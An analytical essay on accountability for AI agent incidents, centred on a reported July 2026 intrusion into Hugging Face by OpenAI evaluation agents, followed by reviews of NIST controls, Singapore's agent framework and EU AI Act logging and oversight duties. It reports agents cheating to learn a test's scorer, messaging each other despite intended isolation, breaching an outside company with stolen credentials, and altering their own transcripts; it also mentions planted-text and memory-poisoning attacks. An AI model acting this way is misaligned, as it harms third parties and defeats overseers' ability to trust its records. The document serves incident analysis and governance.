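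OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its evaluations. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service, and they told Hugging Face. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to its own intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking for credentials to be revoked and hearing that they already had been. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

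Any one of these matches would have been weak evidence, because an outside attacker might have passed through OpenAI's server and many people can hold the same leaked credential. Together, the matches were unlikely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI could then check them against its agents' transcripts.

Hugging Face's access logs alone couldn't have identified the agents, because the agents used credentials that belonged to Hugging Face and its users. Signed delegation credentials wouldn't have helped either, since an agent that uses someone else's credential has no reason to present its own. The method for attributing text without logs would have required OpenAI to give the agents secret keys in advance.

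The match also depended on luck. The alert of 19 July came six days after the intrusion ended, and it concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the two companies might have kept investigating the same incident separately.

### What each organisation's records contained

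Hugging Face had a detailed list of the agents' actions, but much of it came from a source outside the company's control. In a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company explains that it reconstructed the actions from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. The timeline covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and the messages they had sent one another. It gave copies to three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000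 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Organisation | Main evidence | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded actions and its own security alerts | The model, its operator and its reasoning |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, messages between agents, its own security alerts | Hugging Face's assessment of the harm |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Some of the agents' activity, and matters outside the agreed scope |

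The agents' purpose was much easier to establish from the transcripts. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Both are ways of cheating, so the first guess was close, but a list of commands could hardly have shown which one the agents intended.

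The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both findings can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers read, so an investigator would need to know which of the two records they were examining.

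Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, partly because their drafts raised questions about how complete the data was. OpenAI then provided a broader set of transcripts, but they say a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. An outside investigator can't easily find such gaps when the company being investigated selects the data, so the second and third visits were probably as valuable as the first.

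### Reading 17,600 actions

Published figures for the size of the attack differ, mostly because they count different things. Hugging Face's first disclosure described "tens of thousands of automated actions" but said the company's log contained just over 17,000 events. Its later timeline gives about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613. The figure of 70,000 is a separate count of the messages and files the agents sent to each other.

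Measured from the first recovered action, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, to the last, at 14:14 on 13 July, the attack lasted about four and a half days. But the agents spent the first two of those days outside Hugging Face. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's figure of roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. This fits OpenAI's timeline, in which a Hugging Face production machine first disclosed internal data at 04:38 on 11 July. The first disclosure described the same period more loosely as a "weekend".

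Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes several corrections that the companies made to their accounts, including a softer statement about the answer keys. He argues that dated corrections are a good sign because readers can see what each organisation knew and when. In another post, Dubach gives 04:01 on 9 July as the time of the agents' first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox, but OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34. The companies may mean different machines, or one may have had a record that the other lacked.

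At one action a minute, a person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read all 17,600 actions in the log. On 11 July alone the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of more than five a minute. Hugging Face therefore had language models read the log, and says this took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the log within the organisation's own systems. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

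Models can also misread the evidence. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of their analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". A person can check a random sample of the agents' work. If she checks 300 of a model's 17,600 readings, which takes five hours at one a minute, and finds no mistakes, she can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The sample would probably miss a rare mistake about the most important action, so she should also read all the evidence that supports a central finding.

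### The technical cause and the decision to continue

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is detailed and largely convincing. The company was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI hadn't intended an attack, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that it never meant to release. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

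An explanation of why the agents cheated doesn't tell a forum who should have stopped them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, and OpenAI's own report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to the evaluation. The on-call staff advised that it didn't have to stop.
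- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

The decision of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it probably did then. A test of hacking skills will set off security alerts, and the responders had no reason to expect an attack on another company. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew how much control the intruder had gained. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

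Under Chaturvedi and colleagues' requirement of role clarity, a forum would want to know who could stop the evaluation, what that person knew, and who approved resuming it. In its report, OpenAI describes groups such as "on-call response staff" and says it will now define who has the right to make these decisions. That change is sensible, and it suggests that this authority was unclear in July.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company is testing its monitor on an incident it already understands. The evaluation also continued after an alert on 27 June, so the more important change may be a new rule for responders. Previously, somebody needed a reason to stop the agents. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within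 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### Who could demand an explanation

Hugging Face was the injured party and could ask OpenAI questions, but it had no authority over OpenAI's records. Law enforcement agencies could have compelled answers. After OpenAI's announcement, The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and said the case would probably raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

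Wijk and colleagues had the best access of any outsiders, but OpenAI set the terms. They examined the agents' behaviour, while OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. The review also wasn't designed to judge the staff who had let the evaluation continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the review covered 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

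OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published review. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the work. They also disclose a conflict that is harder to avoid. If they were too harsh, other companies might not invite outside researchers after the next incident, and they say this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they shouldn't, but a forum in Bovens's sense needs to be able to ask questions that the actor would prefer not to answer.

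One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong copy of the review, asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The reader thought the law should require this access for incidents above a certain severity if companies wouldn't grant it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. These would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's planned repairs would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

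OpenAI chose the consequences itself. It disabled the evaluation, shut down the family of models involved and, on 25 July, stopped all training of the main one. The plan in its report covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but provides no redress for Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, or for the users whose exposed credentials the agents had used. OpenAI did help affected companies by reporting the flaws its agents had found and working on the fixes. That prevents further harm, but those harmed in the first incident still bear their losses.

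### The Medicare portal and the cost of late notice

The 84 days in the Medicare case consist of two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to become aware of the access, depending on when in August it did so. The Australian government then waited 10 to 40 days for notice. In the Hugging Face case, the second delay was less than a day.

A company can fail to detect an access because its monitoring is inadequate, and in August OpenAI was still extending its monitoring to more of its research. Once the company knows of the access, it decides when to notify the affected organisation. Some delay is reasonable, because the company must confirm the access and work out what the agents did, but it can send a preliminary warning while it investigates. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials before it had established that its agents were behind the intrusion, and Hugging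 Face's reply helped establish that they were.

Hugging Face also depended much less on being notified, because it had itself detected the intrusion, ended it and kept the evidence before it heard from OpenAI. An organisation that hasn't noticed an access can't do any of this. If it deletes its access logs after 90 days and is notified 84 days after the access, it has six days to save the relevant entries. If it deletes them after 60 days, the entries are already gone, and it has to rely on the agents' operator even to learn whether anyone's personal data was exposed.

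An early notice can therefore be short, whether or not a law requires it. It should include the kinds of details that connected the two investigations in July: when the access happened, which credentials and outside accounts the agents used, and which server their requests came from. The operator can explain the cause later, but it should use this notice to ask the recipient to preserve its logs, because the operator can't restore them once they are deleted.

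As a forum, a government has powers that Hugging Face lacked. It can open an inquiry, and a parliament can call witnesses and change the law. But neither can use these powers until it knows there is something to investigate, so a company that controls when notice is given can decide when its own accountability begins.

### A proof that responsibility can't always be divided

Better logs and earlier notice would help to establish what happened. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and agents no amount of evidence would be enough to assign responsibility properly. They prove that four requirements can conflict:

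- Only those who helped to cause an outcome can be responsible for it.
- Nobody's share of the responsibility can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one participant must have a share above some minimum.
- The shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The conflict arises when people and agents form a feedback loop. For example, a diagnostic model advises a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose response affects the next diagnosis. Tibebu and Shemtaga score two aspects of each agent's autonomy from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how often the agent does things its human supervisor would not approve, and epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply each agent's two scores and take the lowest product in the loop, here called L.

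They then argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − L, because every prediction depends on behaviour that the others can't see. With n participants, the shares can add up to at most n(1 − L). The total has to be 1, so the requirements conflict whenever L is greater than 1 − 1/n.

In a loop of three participants, the threshold for L is about 0.667. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of a trading system, L is 0.621, so each participant's share can be up to 0.379. The shares can then total up to 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If L rises to 0.7, the maximum total falls to 0.9, and nobody can be responsible for the remaining 10 per cent. An audit can't fix this unless it also makes the agents more predictable or less independent. The result doesn't apply where people review the agents' output and the agents don't react to the review,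 because that isn't a loop.

The algebra is simple and correct, but the second requirement is much too strict. If a driver runs a red light knowing that this has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a crash, and it does cause one, she can have at most 1 per cent of the responsibility under this requirement. If nobody else was involved, the other 99 per cent belongs to no one. The requirements conflict even in an ordinary accident with no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that responsibility can be divided below the threshold avoids this only by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1. Courts usually ask whether a person should have foreseen a risk and taken precautions, and a small risk of serious harm can be enough.

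In another respect, the theorem is too permissive, because it lets software take a share. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's clinical example, L is 0.175 and the loop contains one doctor and two models. The doctor's share can't exceed 0.825, so the models must take the rest, although they can't face consequences. If only people could have shares, the requirements would conflict well below the threshold.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well. The agents influenced one another, but the theorem requires a loop that includes a person, and OpenAI's report describes no staff member responding to the agents' activity between 8 and 13 July. Over a longer period there was arguably a loop, because staff rebuilt the internal service on 5 and 6 July and agents later adapted to the changes. With two participants the threshold is 0.5. If L were 0.9, an invented but plausible figure,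 80 per cent of the responsibility would belong to nobody. Yet a forum would easily identify OpenAI as the organisation to question, because it started the evaluation, removed the safeguards and resumed testing after a serious compromise.

The theorem also assumes that the feedback settles into a stable pattern, whereas these agents kept gaining access to new systems. Nobody has measured L for any deployed group of agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated systems. This confirms that the formulas agree with each other, but not that they describe real organisations. The theorem would be relevant to the Medicare portal only if a person was responding to the agents as they worked.

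The proof is most useful as a warning against giving every participant an exact percentage of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm they caused together. Under that rule, Hugging Face could seek full redress from OpenAI without first working out how much each of 700 agents had contributed.

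## NIST and Singapore: existing controls applied to agents

Stolen credentials and security alerts that didn't stop anything also occur in incidents without AI, and security specialists wrote controls for them long before anyone deployed an agent. NIST publishes a catalogue of such controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must apply to their systems and many companies use by choice. If these controls already work for agents, an organisation has much less to rebuild.

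NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a full set of controls with guidance that tailors them, here to a particular use of AI. Two of the five uses NIST plans to cover are single agents and groups of agents.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts agents last in the order of release. NIST meant to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, shows no draft for agents as of 20 October 2026. The latest draft there is a January outline for predictive AI. (The page's title follows an executive order of 29 September that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

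Until an agent overlay appears, organisations have to work out for themselves how the catalogue applies. Even a finished overlay may not cover everything a forum would ask about, because the project aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A properly authorised order for an unsuitable drug, for example, may threaten none of these.

### Eight controls applied to an agent

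The second column below paraphrases SP 800-53. The last two columns are inferences from the incidents and experiments described earlier and don't represent NIST's position.

| Control | Requirement (NIST) | Enough for an agent? (inference) | What to add (inference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event logging | Choose which events to log, and justify the choice | Yes, if the organisation chooses the right events | Summaries, memory writes and delegation, as well as tool calls |
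| Content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | Partly | The task, the model version, any approval and the content that led to the action |
| Protection of audit information | Prevent unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Yes | A log that no agent's account can change |
| Non-repudiation | Keep evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed an action | Partly | Separate evidence of what the person authorised and what the agent did |
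| Least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | Partly | Permissions that expire with the task, and limits on combined actions |
| Separation of duties | Divide sensitive duties among different people | No, if agents hold both duties | A person or an independent check on one side |
| Account management | Approve, monitor and disable accounts | Yes, but it has to work much faster | An identity for each agent, a named owner and automatic expiry |
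| Incident response | Prepare for incidents, detect and contain them, and recover | Partly | Stopping sub-agents, saving prompts and warning other organisations |

An organisation could comply with the first two controls and still have a misleading log. If Priya's agent exported the customer list because of planted text, the entry might record a successful export from the customer database at 10:14, requested by the assistant's server, with Priya as the user. That entry would meet the requirement but wrongly attribute the export to Priya. The catalogue lets organisations add fields, so they can record the agent and its task without waiting for a new control.

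The control called "Protection of audit information" forbids unauthorised changes, but an agent that runs under an administrator's account may be authorised to delete the log. The organisation therefore has to restrict what the agent's account can do before this control offers much protection.

The non-repudiation control already mentions processes that act for a person, which describes an agent fairly well. But the person and the process may have decided different things. If the clinician signs a request for a suitable anticoagulant and the agent signs an order for apixaban, the hospital can prove both facts but not that she chose apixaban. Kotz reports that two coalitions concerned with cybersecurity and digital identity asked NIST to distinguish clearly between human intent and what the agent carried out.

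Least privilege requires someone to list what a task needs. This is easy for a program that prints payslips, but much harder when a manager asks an agent to find out why complaints have risen, because the answer could be in the delivery records, the call transcripts or the latest software release. Broad access would allow the agent to finish, but it would also increase the harm a planted instruction could do. If the agent instead starts with narrow access and requests more as needed, users again face frequent prompts that they stop reading.

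Separation of duties works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same fraud. If one agent prepares a payment and another approves it, both may run on the same model and read the same invoice. If each missed 10 per cent of fraudulent invoices and their errors were independent, only 1 per cent would get past both. If they always made the same errors, the second agent would catch nothing the first had missed. A dishonest employee might also control both agents and so hold both duties.

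Account management must cover agents that exist for minutes. If an agent runs for ten minutes with a token that lasts 90 days, the token remains usable for almost 13,000 times as long as the agent needs it, and a quarterly account review would come far too late. Incident response has a similar speed problem, and investigators also need evidence that a standard plan may not mention, such as the prompt and the model version.

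### NIST's questions about agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations of security standards, is working on some of these problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on agents inside organisations and asked for comments between February and April.

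The paper consists mostly of questions. They include how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. Another is what should happen if an agent combines data that its user may see separately but not together. These are among the hardest problems in the table, and NIST was still looking for answers in 2026. For a log of intent, the user's original request, saved by the harness, is better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

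Booth and colleagues list existing standards that could help. OAuth can limit an agent's access, SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM can create and remove identities across many systems. NIST would test combinations of such standards in its laboratory with commercial products and then publish a practice guide.

The proposed scope leaves out two kinds of case that matter for accountability. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face identify its intruders. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions from them, so it probably doesn't cover EchoLeak.

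The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project is still at the planning stage.

*Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo, draws on the comments and gives a good indication of NIST's direction. It argues that each agent needs its own identity and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. The post says that letting an agent use a person's login or run under their account undermines non-repudiation, particularly for financial transactions and health records.

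The post also warns about approval fatigue and compares it to attacks where a criminal with a stolen password keeps sending login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve".

Other official and industry sources largely agree about identity. Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request on agent security and finds a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners also recommends a distinct identity for every agent.

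### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published much more detailed guidance on agents than NIST. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework's first version on 22 January. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, published the current version, 1.5, in May and updated it in June after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

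The framework starts with a question that a catalogue of security controls can easily miss, which is whether an agent should do the job at all. An organisation weighs how bad an error would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could reverse it. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests in this way:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
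| 60% | Password resets and access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Propose a repair that an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes and releases to live systems | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to save human attention for the requests that need it. But Dayos counts everything in the first group as fully reversible, including access requests, which may not be. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but if a reviewer looks two weeks later, the person may already have read a confidential file, and the company can't undo that.

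IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique, verifiable identity and keeping all identities in a central register. Each identity should belong to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and the organisation should record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. Assigning an identity to a department or a supervising agent provides less role clarity than Chaturvedi and colleagues ask for. Department ownership can obscure who made a decision, and a supervising agent can't bear consequences, so a named person should be accountable in both cases.

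To keep human approval meaningful, the framework suggests measuring how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. As with the approval rates for Claude Code, a low rejection rate doesn't prove inattention, but the measurements are easy to collect, and an organisation can use them to decide where to look more closely.

The framework also calls for short approval requests that make the risk clear. Tencent's coding assistant, for example, explains complicated commands in plain language. This should help users who can't read the code, but an organisation should check which software writes the explanation. If the agent's own model writes it, text planted in the model's input could cause it to describe a dangerous command as routine.

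For technical controls, IMDA prefers limits built into the system over instructions in the prompt. It also recommends introducing agents gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to MCP servers. It prepared central logging and a list of approved servers before extending access to other agencies.

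The framework calls for complete audit trails and says that nobody should be able to delete "problematic agent trajectories and failures". Organisations should protect the other records too, because a session that poisons an agent's memory may look as ordinary as the purchase in Zou and colleagues' example.

The advice on users is the least convincing part when agents take actions. It is useful to tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact, and to train them to spot common failures. IMDA also gives the example of asking users to double-check all the information an agent provides, which works for a draft but comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. A forum should be wary of an organisation that cites its user guidance to argue that someone else was responsible.

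The framework's case studies, which the organisations supplied themselves, are evidence that organisations are adopting parts of this approach. They cover savings more than safety. Dayos reports that its agent cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year, and Cyber Sierra reports that its agents reduced a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but neither gives an error rate. The case studies therefore show that companies can run these controls, but do not show how much harm the controls prevent.

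Google and several Singapore agencies reported failures more openly in their test of agents that operate a computer screen. An agent that filled in applications for social assistance included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. Another agent, used to test chatbots, sometimes followed a malicious chatbot's instruction to visit an arbitrary web address. The framework gives no rates for either failure. Access controls can't solve the first problem, because the agent was allowed to read the details and to fill in the form.

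### Whether an agent is another kind of software account

Specialists disagree about how much such examples matter. Some regard an agent as another software account, of the kind organisations have managed for decades. NIST comes close to this view when it describes shared logins, permanent keys and excessive access as old problems that existing standards can reduce. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* similarly argues that its own framework already names logging, kill switches, sandboxes, rate limits and human approval as controls, so organisations mainly need to choose among them.

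However, a listed control can still fail on an agent. The Stanford list includes kill switches, but the agent frameworks that Khan tested didn't stop reliably.

Critics say that an agent's unpredictable choices require new controls. One commenter on NIST's post argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Another pointed out that an agent could drift away from the original purpose even if every identity was known and every authorisation was valid. Some of the other commenters sell products for this problem, but the objection is serious.

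Agents make old weaknesses in permissions much more dangerous. An ordinary payroll program may have access to far more than it needs, but its code uses only part of that access, and engineers can read the code in advance. An agent may try anything that its credentials allow. The PocketOS token could delete storage volumes from the day Crane created it, but this did no harm until an agent went looking for a way to solve its problem. The added danger supports NIST's advice to fix these weaknesses first, but it also means an organisation can't assume that permissions which were safe for a program are safe for an agent.

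IMDA cites OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, in naming memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise as common threats to agents. SP 800-53 already addresses privilege compromise, in which an attacker gains or abuses access rights. It has no control named after memory poisoning, in which planted text influences a later task, or tool misuse, in which an agent uses a permitted tool for a harmful purpose. Both can happen while every account has the correct permissions, which suggests that the older controls need more detail in these areas.

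Surapani and colleagues take a middle position, which fits this evidence best. They say that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new, but that it is new for software to plan unpredictably, discover tools as it works, act for several parties and read untrusted text all at once. They therefore want the system to consider, before each tool call, who gave the agent its authority and whether the content that prompted the call was entitled to use that authority.

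Account controls mainly deal with the first of these. SP 800-53 also has a control relevant to the second, which covers the flow of information within and between systems. Labels like those in FIDES could be one way to apply it. Combinations of permitted calls are harder to control in advance, as when Priya's agent works out a pricing strategy from individual contracts.

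## The EU AI Act: logging and oversight duties applied to agents

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make logging and human oversight compulsory for companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems in the European Union, whereas NIST's catalogue and Singapore's framework are voluntary for most companies. The Act has no rules specific to tool calls, so companies have to work out how its general duties apply to an agent.

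The duties below apply only to high-risk systems. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Most of the wording discussed here comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

| Article | Duty | Who bears it |
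| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Provider |
| 25 | Take on the provider's duties after certain changes to a system | Whoever makes the change |
| 26 | Assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Deployer |
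| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider |

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's high-risk duties from their original date of 2 August 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Annex III uses include employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Several papers give dates that are now wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues, for example, write that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

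If a vendor has already put a type of agent on the market by these dates, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A vendor may replace the language model behind its agent several times a year. It is unclear whether this counts as a significant change, and vendors will have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

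It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which don't include Article 73. But Section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

The European Union's original Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies in stages. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind on which other companies build agents, began on 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties do not require anyone to log what an agent did in a particular case, such as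 when handling a job applicant.

### An agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent that a vendor built on another company's model. The agent reads applications, checks qualifications in outside databases, scores the applicants and emails rejections.

Recruitment is an Annex III use, but not every recruitment system is high-risk. Surapani and colleagues explain that the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work that don't materially influence a decision. These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. The agent evaluates each applicant's suitability from personal data, which is profiling, so it is high-risk.

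Adding a human reviewer wouldn't change this. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, not as a way to avoid it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The draft also assesses agentic systems as a whole, so the vendor couldn't avoid the duties by dividing the database checks, scoring and emails among three agents.

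Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, point out that the draft covers only classification and that the Commission will publish guidance on compliance later. Until then, companies have to rely on the text of the Act and on commentators who disagree about it.

### What counts as an event

Article 12 requires a recruitment agent's logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. It doesn't list the events that the agent must record. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act does require logs to contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

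For the recruitment agent, an event is therefore anything someone would need to know for these purposes. Database queries and rejections clearly qualify, and some of what happens between tool calls probably does too. For example, if the employer tells the agent to ignore gaps in employment, which often reflect parental leave or illness, and the harness leaves this instruction out of a summary, the agent may start to discriminate.

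The log should also record changes to the agent, because a new model or database could be a substantial modification. Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail covers such changes, and they link it to Article 12.

A tool-call log might show that the agent emailed a rejection to applicant 312 at 10:14. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties.

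Surapani and colleagues observe that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability, and not a particular architecture. This gives the vendor of a recruitment agent only a weak argument that a tool-call log is enough. Suppose the agent rejects 300 of 400 applicants, and 40 of the 300 have gaps in their employment. The log would show 300 emails, but not whether the gaps counted against those 40 people. The vendor and the employer would be unable to monitor one of the most important risks of such a system.

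A European standard on logging could settle many of these details, because the Act presumes that a company complies with a duty if it follows an officially recognised standard covering that duty. But the standards for high-risk systems are late, and the European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

### Whether permission in advance is effective oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. Oversight must also suit the system's risks and level of autonomy.

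The AI Act does not require a recruiter to approve each rejection. For remote biometric identification, however, the deployer generally cannot act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. This difference suggests that oversight of recruitment can take other forms.

Commentators disagree about which forms of oversight are adequate. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a person approving or rejecting a proposed action, with the decision logged, as precisely the oversight that the Act envisions. But Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Evidence on Claude Code's permission prompts suggests that a recruiter who approves 300 candidate rejections in a row may catch very few mistakes.

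*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to an agent's actions has structural limits, and that people should specify in advance what it may do, oversee the run and inspect the results. It maps this approach onto the abilities listed in Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more sceptical of Article 14, which it says assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions.

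Permission in advance can be part of effective oversight, but the Act's text doesn't support relying on it alone. People must be able to oversee the agent during use and override it "in any particular situation". An employer could authorise the agent to reject applicants for a nursing post when the official register shows no licence, since applying this rule takes little judgement. Other proposed rejections could go to a recruiter. If all rejection emails waited in a queue for two days, she could also correct mistakes before applicants heard about them. Without the queue, she might have to write again to someone who had already accepted another job.

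The agent must also be able to halt "in a safe state". If the recruiter stops it after it has sent 120 of 300 emails, the other 180 must not go out, and she needs to know which applicants it has already emailed. The vendor should test this before selling the agent.

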